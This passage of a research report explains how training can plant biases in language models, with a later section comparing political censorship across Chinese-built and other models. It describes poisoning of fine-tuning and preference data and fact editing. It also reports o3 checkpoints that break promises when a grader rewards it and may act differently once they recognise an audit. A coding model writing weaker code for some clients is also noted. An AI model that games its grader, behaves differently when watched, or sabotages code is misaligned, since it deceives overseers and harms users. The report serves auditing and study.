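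Model size made no consistent difference in these experiments, unlike in the earlier ones. The wording of the examples mattered more, since mentioning the item five times instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. The effect fell from 34% in 100-word texts to 12% in 1,000-word texts. Commercial developers use far more than 1,000 examples, and these models were trained on each example up to six times, so the rates are a poor guide to how many examples it would take to alter a commercial chatbot.

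*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which training on 100 to 500 left-leaning or right-leaning answers gave a model the same leaning on topics the examples didn't cover. Altered examples can also promote something unrelated to their subject. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a model that reasons before it answers learned to advertise NordVPN, an internet privacy service, from altered examples about organic chemistry. A developer who checked only the training examples about internet privacy would have found nothing wrong.

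*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting altered data with clean data can strengthen its effect. In one of its experiments, Qwen3-8B learned to respond in a different language to each of five names in the prompt. Contrasting examples may strengthen the planted behaviour by teaching the model when not to show it, which would also explain why the habit in *PoisonForge* leaked so little.

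A planted bias can also pass from one model to another. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 25 altered training examples biased a model, and the bias grew stronger in a second model trained on the first one's output. Developers often make small models this way, as DeepSeek did when it trained smaller models on R1's output.

### How a reward enlarges an existing habit

Example answers show a model what to write. In reward training, the model writes its own answers, and scores determine which of them become more probable. The developer usually also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, partly because the scores are less reliable for answers unlike those it already gives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard result for the best possible model under this arrangement:

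π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here *x* is the user's question and *y* is a possible answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π\*(y|x) is the probability after ideal training. r(x,y) is the reward for the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a larger β keeps the trained model closer to it. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The actual probability of each answer is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all possible answers.

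Suppose the starting model evades a question 10% of the time and answers it directly 90% of the time. Evasive answers earn one point more than direct ones, and β is 0.25. The weight on evasion becomes 0.10 × exp(1/0.25), or about 5.46. Direct answers earn nothing extra, so their weight stays at 0.90. The trained model therefore evades the question about 86% of the time, which is 5.46/(5.46 + 0.90).

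*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it. In the example, the odds of evasion start at 1 to 9. The reward multiplies them by 54.6, which raises them to about 6 to 1. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, were 0.5, the multiplier would be only 7.4 and the model would evade 45% of the time.

The starting rate matters as much as the reward. If the model had evaded the question 1% of the time, the same extra point would have brought it to 36%, and if it had never done so, no reward could have changed that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When a model starts with a behaviour at rate *p*, the change from reward training contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero when the behaviour almost never or almost always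 occurs. A developer who wants a new kind of evasion would therefore usually teach it with example answers before reinforcing it with rewards. Real training only approximates the formula, since developers work with a limited number of comparisons and the model cannot represent every possible set of probabilities.

The formula also works in reverse. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, point out that the difference between any two models can be written as a reward that would turn one into the other. This reward is β · log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)), plus a constant for each question. They tested this by training a small Gemma model from Google to favour ten words connected with authority, then comparing it with the original. The comparison worked best when they gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to produce.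 An outsider with the weights from before and after post-training could use the same calculation to look for subjects that the training favoured or discouraged. The calculation would not show how the developer had produced the difference, and without knowing β the outsider could recover only the relative size of the rewards.

### Where the extra point comes from

Developers commonly turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which Waight and colleagues used to compare chatbots. Here the strength of an answer with reward *r* is exp(*r*), so raters prefer an answer 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher than the other answer's. If raters chose the evasive answer in 73% of comparisons, the training in the example would make the language model evade 86% of the time.

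A company can tell its raters to prefer evasive answers, but raters may also prefer them without being told to. Shapira and colleagues study models' related tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They suggest raters may choose an answer because it sounds supportive or because they share the user's mistake. By the same reasoning, raters who grew up with one government's account of an event could reward that account without being told to.

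Shapira and colleagues tested whether actual rewards have such a bias, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models, which are trained to predict raters' choices. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. On the questions where agreement scored higher, choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the user, and on the others it made agreement less likely. This selection doesn't change the weights, but the researchers also found more agreement in a model whose weights had gone through reward training.

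The reward model can also introduce preferences that the raters never expressed, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues examined ten reward models built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They scored every token in the vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same comparisons, yet the one built from Gemma scored forms of "Love" highest and the one built from Llama scored forms of "Freedom" highest. The original language models already differed in the same way. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and was hard to remove with more data. The experiment shows how a slant from pretraining could influence the reward as well as the model, although it tested one-word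 answers rather than full accounts of political events.

Some developers have a model grade the answers against a written policy instead of using human raters. They could reward evasion deliberately, with a rule against discussing a party leader, or accidentally, with a rule that asks for care with sensitive subjects, if the grader scores evasion as careful. The accidental case is one way that safety training causes over-refusal. Shapira and colleagues see grading by explicit rules as a possible way to avoid raters' biases, but it gives more influence to whoever writes the rules and to the model that applies them.

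Training can promote an idea by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit partly to training an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which it had "unknowingly" given such metaphors especially high rewards. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the faulty reward.

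Mentions of goblins are easy to notice, and OpenAI could inspect its own rewards. If the same mistake had favoured a mild political phrase, users might not have noticed a pattern, and outsiders could not have inspected the reward that caused it.

### Altered preference data

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of tampering with the comparisons from which a reward model learns. They tried to make a model mention each of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, favourably in some tests and unfavourably in others. They used two public datasets, which made 24 cases in total. The altered comparisons, 1% to 5% of the original number, mostly trained the reward model to prefer answers that mentioned the target in the chosen tone. The researchers also added these answers to the fine-tuning examples.

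They then trained a model with 11 billion weights in three rounds. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. In 18 of the 24 cases, mentions in the chosen tone rose over the rounds to at least 10% of the test prompts. When the chosen tone was favourable, all six targets on one dataset and four of six on the other appeared in at least 95% of the answers, even where they had nothing to do with the question. Unfavourable mentions were harder to train into the model, and in five cases they stayed at or below 3%.

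The tampering did not reduce the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons, so a standard check would not have revealed it. On one dataset, though, a reward model trained on clean data already scored the planted answers above the original favourites about 65% of the time. A language model wrote the planted answers, while the originals came from Reddit, so some of the tampering's success on that dataset may be due to better writing.

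As the reward formula predicts, success depended on how often the model already mentioned the target in the chosen tone after the first fine-tuning. The attack succeeded whenever that rate was above 5.3% of answers. When the researchers used a clean reward model to select among the altered model's answers, it rarely selected the planted ones until they made up a majority. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend taking the comparisons and the example answers from different sources, so that one contaminated dataset cannot affect both.

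*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests tampering with Direct Preference Optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for training a model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. In 10% of the comparisons, the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI that the user had not asked for, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. The models learned to assign the negative answer a higher probability than the neutral one, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

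### Models that learn to please their grader

In the experiments so far, a reward made a particular kind of answer more common. Reward training can also teach a model to work out and produce whatever will score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's wishes, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

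Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They used copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on synthetic documents, much like those of Slocum and colleagues, describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. They trained a second version on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both versions a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

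The copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both versions of the late copy had learned that somebody at OpenAI wanted honesty, so the large gap between them comes from whether that person was the grader. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as a preference for double quotation marks, dependence on what the grader supposedly wanted also tended to rise during training.

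None of these tests concerned a censored or promoted subject, and the copies were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. But if a model evades a subject because it expects a grader to reward evasion, its behaviour may change with its beliefs about who is grading. It could answer frankly in an audit that it recognises as a test of censorship and still evade the subject elsewhere. Retraining might not solve this problem. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may teach such a model only what graders reward in particular settings.

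### Editing a single fact

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning adjust the weights through many examples. A developer can also calculate a change to the weights that replaces one fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced a method for this called ROME.

ROME treats a matrix of weights inside the model as a memory. When the model reads a name, the matrix *W* receives a list of numbers *k* that represents the name and returns another list *v* that contributes facts about it. The editor computes a list *v*\* that would make the model produce the new fact, then adds a small correction Δ to the matrix so that (*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*\*. The correction has rank one, so it can only add a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the output. The multiple depends on the input, and the method aims to leave the output for other names nearly unchanged. *Locating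 and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to a model with a different internal design and gives the example of replacing France with England as the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president.

Such an edit changes a fact in only one direction. The model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so falsifying both would take two edits. An auditor who suspects an edit can therefore ask about the fact in reverse, starting from the Space Needle instead of Seattle. This test would probably work less well on the false claims that Slocum and colleagues planted with thousands of documents, because their models used those claims in many different tasks.

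ROME edits one fact at a time, but Meng and colleagues later developed a method that makes many edits at once. They intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and they warn that edited models also make up plausible details.

### Unlearning, and how knowledge returns

Unlearning is further training meant to remove information from a finished model. Developers study it mainly for removing private or dangerous information, but a censor could use it too. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen the material. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to give nearly random output on the unwanted subject while keeping its other abilities.

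Much of the evidence suggests that unlearning often blocks access to knowledge without removing it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) retrained several models on the material they had supposedly forgotten. After unlearning with common methods, models quickly regained the knowledge. A newer method made them more resistant to relearning, but less so than a model trained again without the material.

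A model that recovers forgotten material after being retrained on it may simply have learned it again. Retraining on unrelated data avoids this problem. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models tended to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not contain it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) also found recovery after unrelated fine-tuning, and measured how the weights changed. Almost all of the change was along the same line as the change made by unlearning, which suggests that the extra training mainly undid the erasure. An auditor who has a model's weights could therefore train it on unrelated text to see whether details of a missing subject come back.

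"Unlearned" knowledge can sometimes be recovered without changing the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) explains unlearning as shifting the model's attention away from certain key words in a question. In its experiments, emphasising those words in the prompt recovered about twice as much of this knowledge as drawing varied answers at random. The method requires only sending questions and reading answers (black-box access), so an outsider could use it on a closed model.

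Measurements inside the models support the same conclusion. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the intermediate numbers that a model computes for the same text before and after unlearning. A model processes text in a series of layers. The numbers barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end, where the model forms its output. In the paper's interpretation, the method left the knowledge largely intact and changed how the model expresses it.

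*Representational Inertia* (2026) ran text through the early layers of the original model and passed the result to the later layers of the unlearned one. With the unlearning method RMU, the later layers then gave the supposedly forgotten answers. With another method, ELM, this happened only once the original model had supplied almost all of the edited layers. The original model still has the knowledge and may have passed it on, so the paper also calculated a correction from the unlearned model alone. This correction recovered part of the missing performance, so at least some of the knowledge had survived.

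### Golden Gate Claude

Fine-tuning, reward training, fact editing and unlearning all change the weights, so any copy of the model's files includes their effects. Anthropic produced one of the best-known examples of promotion without changing the files. In May 2024, its researchers identified millions of "features", or patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active whenever the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it.

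The researchers turned this feature up and put the modified model online for 24 hours as a demonstration. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the model mentioned the bridge in most of its replies. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when he asked the model for pet pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

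Anthropic changed Claude's activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes text. Willison notes that it did this during inference, while the model was running. Anthropic stressed that it had neither fine-tuned the model nor added a system prompt. A copy of Claude's weights made that day would not have produced unusual talk of bridges unless the person running it had added the same adjustment. Reading the system prompt would not have explained the behaviour either.

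If a run-time adjustment adds the same amount to a layer's activations for every text, a developer can build it into the weights, so that anyone who downloads the model gets the effect. Researchers can also adjust activations to weaken a tendency. They find a direction in the space of activations along which the tendency varies, then reduce the model's activity along it.

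## Comparisons of Chinese-built models with others

Outsiders compare models from different developers by asking them the same questions and looking for differences that match the developers' circumstances, because they can't change one part of a commercial model's training and retrain it, as researchers did with their own models in the experiments above. Many of the comparisons concern China, where the law requires companies to restrict what their models say about politics, and where companies publish many of the leading open-weight models.

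### What Chinese law requires

China's government has long made internet companies responsible for removing forbidden content from their platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises them and can fine them or shut them down. In the summer of 2023 the government extended this system to AI through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image, but it names no particular events or people.

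Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the CAC before they open a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to the public. In 2024, companies did so for 238 services. Companies must also use lawful training data, and prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Data selection and retraining change a model's weights, but a filter may not.

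The CAC also checks models after release. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute cited by Pan and Xu, the agency's auditors look for "high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. An answer that repeats the official account would presumably count as appropriate, so a company doesn't have to make its model refuse to answer. During a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, while two other companies improved the software that recognises and blocks sensitive content.

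Some Chinese tests of general ability also cover politics. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes CMMLU, a benchmark of real exam questions whose "security study" section covers China's military and American strategy. Training a model to do well on such a test also trains it to give the answers Chinese examiners expect.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China are more heavily censored than others. Their four Chinese models were Baichuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2, and an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2.

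The researchers wrote 145 requests of the form "Please tell me about...". The subjects came from events the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. Each conversation contained all the requests in random order. The researchers aimed for 100 conversations per model but obtained fewer with Ernie Bot. They counted a response as a refusal if it was under 100 characters long and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human readers' judgements more than 90% of the time.

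When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the requests, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The uncensored Llama had the highest rate in this second group, which suggests that the rule for identifying refusals catches some responses unrelated to censorship. Its key phrases include "I do not know", so it counts honest admissions of ignorance as refusals. That could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for Baichuan's 60%.

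The 100 conversations make each model's refusal rate precise, but the study still compares only four Chinese companies with two American ones. OpenAI or Meta built every non-Chinese model or the model it was based on. The study therefore can't show how Chinese models differ from those of, say, France or South Korea.

Pan and Xu also measured how often answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. The rate was about 22% for DeepSeek, between 6% and 10% for the GPT models, and about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM. Baichuan therefore mostly refused, while DeepSeek refused often and also gave many wrong answers.

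The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model answered that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. Others avoided the subject. One account of internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully. Others were made up. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

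The false answer about Liu does not show whether the model had learned who he was. Pan and Xu acknowledge that a model may also invent facts because its data included too little about a subject, and Chinese censors have removed a great deal of text about Liu. The reply about Wei is stronger evidence of training, because it refers to official information and includes a lecture about obeying the law.

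Shorter answers are weaker evidence of censorship. In Pan and Xu's study, the Chinese models wrote less on average, even with refusals excluded. However, the supplement shows that ChatGLM's remaining answers averaged 447 characters, compared with about 385 for GPT-4. GPT-4o averaged nearly 1,000, and without it the averages of the two groups would be almost equal.

Censorship also affected a nonpolitical question when DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing. Pan and Xu suggest that the reason may be nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

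### Why the gap between developers matters

A difference between Chinese and American models need not come from censorship by the developer. Chinese models may simply have read more Chinese text, from which the state has already removed much of what it dislikes. To test this explanation, Pan and Xu put the same questions to the models in English. (They could not include Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.)

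The models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American developers. An American model asked in Chinese still answered nearly everything. Chinese training text influences a model most when the question is in Chinese, so if it were the main cause of the refusals, GPT-4 should refuse often in Chinese and Baichuan should refuse far less in English. Something the Chinese developers did that affected both languages must therefore account for much of the gap.

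This does not rule out pretraining data altogether. Two companies that collect Chinese web pages can select different ones, and Baichuan's new collection rules show that the CAC is interested in which pages they choose. Models also carry some of what they learn in one language into another, as Waight and colleagues found when they added scripted news to Llama. But the wording of the refusals suggests that they come from a later stage of training. ChatGLM often replied that "as an AI assistant" it could provide only objective information. Such phrasing is rare in answers on web pages, but developers commonly teach it in post-training.

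Pan and Xu sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, so a filter could also have produced some of the refusals. Their results establish a difference between the services, but only a test of downloaded copies would show how much of that difference lies in the weights.

The researchers considered whether Chinese models refused more because they were less capable or because Chinese customers wanted something different. They compared the full set of questions with 30 less sensitive ones, on subjects that people in China can discuss publicly or that the government publicises. These included Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution, the charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. On these questions, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller. A model that refused because it was generally weak or cautious should have refused these questions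 about as often as the other questions.

This check has a weakness. The researchers chose the 30 subjects by their own judgement, then confirmed that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. A Chinese model has also had plenty of text to learn from on any subject that passes this test, so the smaller gap is consistent with missing knowledge as well as deliberate suppression. Only the English questions help separate the two, because English text about the sensitive subjects is easier to find.

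Release dates also suggest that regulation may have increased refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released afterwards. The American models showed little change over the same period. But this comparison depends on one early model from one developer, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. They describe their whole study as observational, because it compares existing models and does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

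### DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and its answers

The two 2025 studies of DeepSeek-R1 give a different picture of how often DeepSeek's models refuse. Only 2.7% of the censored responses that Naseh and colleagues collected were open refusals. Qiu and colleagues received no substantive response for just 12 of their 646 topics (1.9%). DeepSeek's interface returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of these and an empty reply for the other eight.

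These figures are compatible with the 36% that Pan and Xu report, because the studies counted different things. The 2.7% is a share of censored responses, not of all questions. Qiu and colleagues' 1.9% covers only cases in which R1 produced neither reasoning nor an answer. They would have counted a short apology after a page of reasoning among the 72 answers, mentioned earlier, that contained none of the key words from the reasoning. The requests also differed. A model can answer "Please comment on this social issue in China" with general remarks, but it needs particular facts to answer "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu."

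The 72 answers were most common on topics about the legal system, politics and history, and absent on the environment and technology. Most concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Baichuan's refusals followed a similar order in Pan and Xu's study, occurring most often on democratic movements, then on ethnic issues and protests, and seldom on Chinese leaders and policies. The subjects that Chinese censors remove most consistently from social media are also those that might lead to street protests.

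Qiu and colleagues tried to identify what R1 had left out. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, another model from the same company, and treated V3's response as the answer that the reasoning should have produced. On topics about particular events, R1's own answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "transparency", "fact" and "policy". But V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt and may have responded by assessing it, which would explain why "review", "suggestion" and "improve" were also among the most common missing words. V3 may also have its own political slant. The count of key words is stronger evidence, because both texts came from R1 and the researchers could compare the result with harmless topics.

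*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions based on Chinese news, each asked in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. It found that both the model and the language affected the amount of propaganda in the answers.

### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has evaluated several Chinese models, but its 2026 reports mostly concern matters other than censorship or the promotion of ideas. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 September 2026. In July, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute jointly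 evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and CAISI's report again compares the model's hacking ability with that of its rivals.

Neither CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) nor its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes a result on censorship. CAISI (2026) covers V4 Pro's capabilities and cost. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and it warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards. Using the same method to ask political questions would remove the uncertainty about filters in Pan and Xu's study.

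CAISI measured political slant in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. For each question, it counted how many of a list of Communist Party talking points the model's answer agreed with. CAISI reports that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, much like DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

CAISI describes a high score as censorship, but the score measures agreement with the party, which is closer to what this report calls a slanted answer. A model that refused every question would agree with nothing and presumably score close to zero. Pan and Xu's refusal rate would detect that model's censorship but miss a model that answered every question with the party's view.

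CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found that the company's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did, according to NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI. That ratio doesn't show how common such answers were. CAISI later expanded its set of questions, so the scores for Kimi can't be compared with those in the earlier report. CAISI is part of the US government, which treats Chinese AI companies as rivals, but its findings agree with those of university researchers.

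Tests of consumer chatbots have found that they answer less freely. *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked three Chinese chatbots questions in Simplified Chinese, using accounts set to New York. All three repeated the government's authorised wording on the legitimacy of one-party rule and the current leadership, even though the accounts appeared to be outside China.

### Large differences among newer models

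By late 2026, Chinese models no longer usually avoided criticising the government by refusing to answer. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, using hundreds of questions in five languages. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did, and they often endorsed official positions instead. Alibaba's Qwen family showed a similar shift from refusing questions to endorsing official positions.

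The German company Aleph Alpha found both censorship and promotion of ideas when it asked six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot 967 questions on sensitive subjects. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, gives the results, which Aleph Alpha published on 28 September 2026. Only 17% to 41% of the models' answers were balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions.

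Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time, and Mistral Small, a French model, did so 92% of the time. The 22-point gap between these two Western models shows that national origin is not the only influence on the score. Jarvis AI also notes that Aleph Alpha sells AI systems to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign ones, so it benefits when Chinese models look bad. However, Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so others can check its judgements.

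Aleph Alpha found that the Chinese models were mostly balanced on general questions unrelated to China. When asked about censorship in the United States, however, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced account and ended by defending Chinese internet controls as a way to keep society stable. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European research institute CEIAS, reports similar spillover into questions about other countries, which an audit limited to Tiananmen and Taiwan would miss.

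Ozerov found that some Chinese models openly criticise the Chinese government. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Chinese and Western models overlap on Ozerov's chart, which runs from DeepSeek R1 to xAI's Grok 4.7. China's MiMo V2.6 Pro appears among the Western models, and the South Korean model Solar Pro 4 appears among the Chinese ones. Some American models also occasionally repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

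*Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar spread among Chinese open-weight models. Qwen3-32B scored far lower for bias than MiniMax-M2.7, and the post suggests that Chinese companies have some freedom in how much they censor. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored lowest for bias, but the language model that judged the answers was closely related to it, so its rank may partly reflect a judge's preference for answers like its own.

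Ozerov's scale counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". An accurate statement that China had reduced poverty could therefore count as pro-China. The scale is suitable for comparing models, but a score above zero does not by itself show that an answer is false or that a developer suppressed something.

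Most of the models, American ones included, were also more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 15 of 17 models took a different position on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese than in English. Some of the Chinese models refused to answer.

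Vals AI then told models in the system prompt that a company in a particular country was using them. Some were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. A model's pretraining text is the same in both cases, so its answers must also depend on what seems appropriate for the audience. This makes differences between languages harder to interpret, because a developer could train a model to follow Chinese rules only when it appears to be serving Chinese users, and the result would look much like the effect of Chinese training text. Kimi's scores of 26% in Chinese and 7% in English fit either explanation.

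When Vals AI required yes-or-no answers, results sometimes changed substantially, and models more often reasoned about which answer was expected. When it ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, they usually refused less and endorsed fewer official positions. A model's score therefore depends on the answer format and the software it runs in, details that rarely appear in headlines.

### Computer code and the client's name

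Political slant might also affect non-political tasks. Vals AI found that in routine work, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, insert wording that implies Taiwan is part of China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

In Hirundo's test, Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure programs for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. If the result holds, this is a more serious example. A customer who tested the model without naming a client would not have seen the gap.

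The gap could have several causes. A developer might have trained the model to write worse code for American military clients. The model might also have learned different styles of code from the texts in which such clients appear, or the gap might be an unintended side effect of training on political subjects. Hirundo says it can't tell whether the gap is deliberate. It also sells repairs, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults. To show that the problem is specific to Chinese models, a tester would have to run the same requests on coding models built elsewhere. If an American model also wrote weaker code for the same client, Chinese policy could not be the reason for that model's behavior. Repeating the test on several kinds of program, with several invented clients from each country, would show whether the client's nationality matters or only the names Hirundo used.

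### Law, market, data and copying

Chinese law best explains the pattern of subjects. The models' answers are most guarded on protests, dissidents and ethnic minorities, which the censors also suppress most heavily, and much less so on subjects that the government lets people discuss. The law can't explain everything, though, because it applies equally to companies whose models behave very differently. Companies may interpret its broad categories differently, or some may rely on filters in their Chinese services and leave the weights less restricted. ChatGLM's low refusal rate might also reflect the habits of its developer, now called Z.ai, which also made GLM-5.3 Flash. That model gave its frank answer on human rights three years after the rules took effect.

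Commercial motives are hard to separate from legal ones. A Chinese bank may want a chatbot to avoid politics because it fears the regulator. Sales abroad give companies a reason to loosen the restrictions, which might explain why Kimi K2 Thinking follows the party line less in English. None of these studies measured what customers asked for, so the evidence for commercial motives is indirect.

Training data certainly contributes, since even American models become more favourable to China when the question is in Chinese. But training data alone does not explain why Chinese developers' models also refused questions in English so much more often than American models did.

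American officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a congressional report's finding that it is "highly likely" that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to create R1. Mahmood adds that DeepSeek-V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. If the accusation is true, distillation would have made DeepSeek's answers more like ChatGPT's. It could explain some of the facts R1 can state and some of its ordinary safety refusals, but not its praise of the Communist Party.

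Models built elsewhere could also pick up Chinese censorship by training on the output of Chinese models. Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. According to Jarvis AI, DeepSeek and Qwen models generated about 3,500 of the 9.3 million examples in Nemotron's later training, or less than 0.04%. Aleph Alpha suspects that these examples passed on the slant. The experiments on altered answers show that a small number of examples can affect a model, but with a share this low, the slant may have other causes. Nvidia could test Aleph Alpha's explanation by repeating the training without those examples.

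Companies that build directly on a Chinese model inherit its weights. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that these companies struggled to remove the party's guidance. Ozerov reports more success with some modified versions of Qwen, which endorsed official positions less often but still showed the original slant in places.

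## Over-refusal: harmless subjects suppressed by safety training

Models from outside China also decline political requests. Developers in many countries train their models to refuse help with weapons, fraud and other dangers, and the same training makes them refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The effect on a user who can't get help with a lawful subject is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

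### How safety training overshoots

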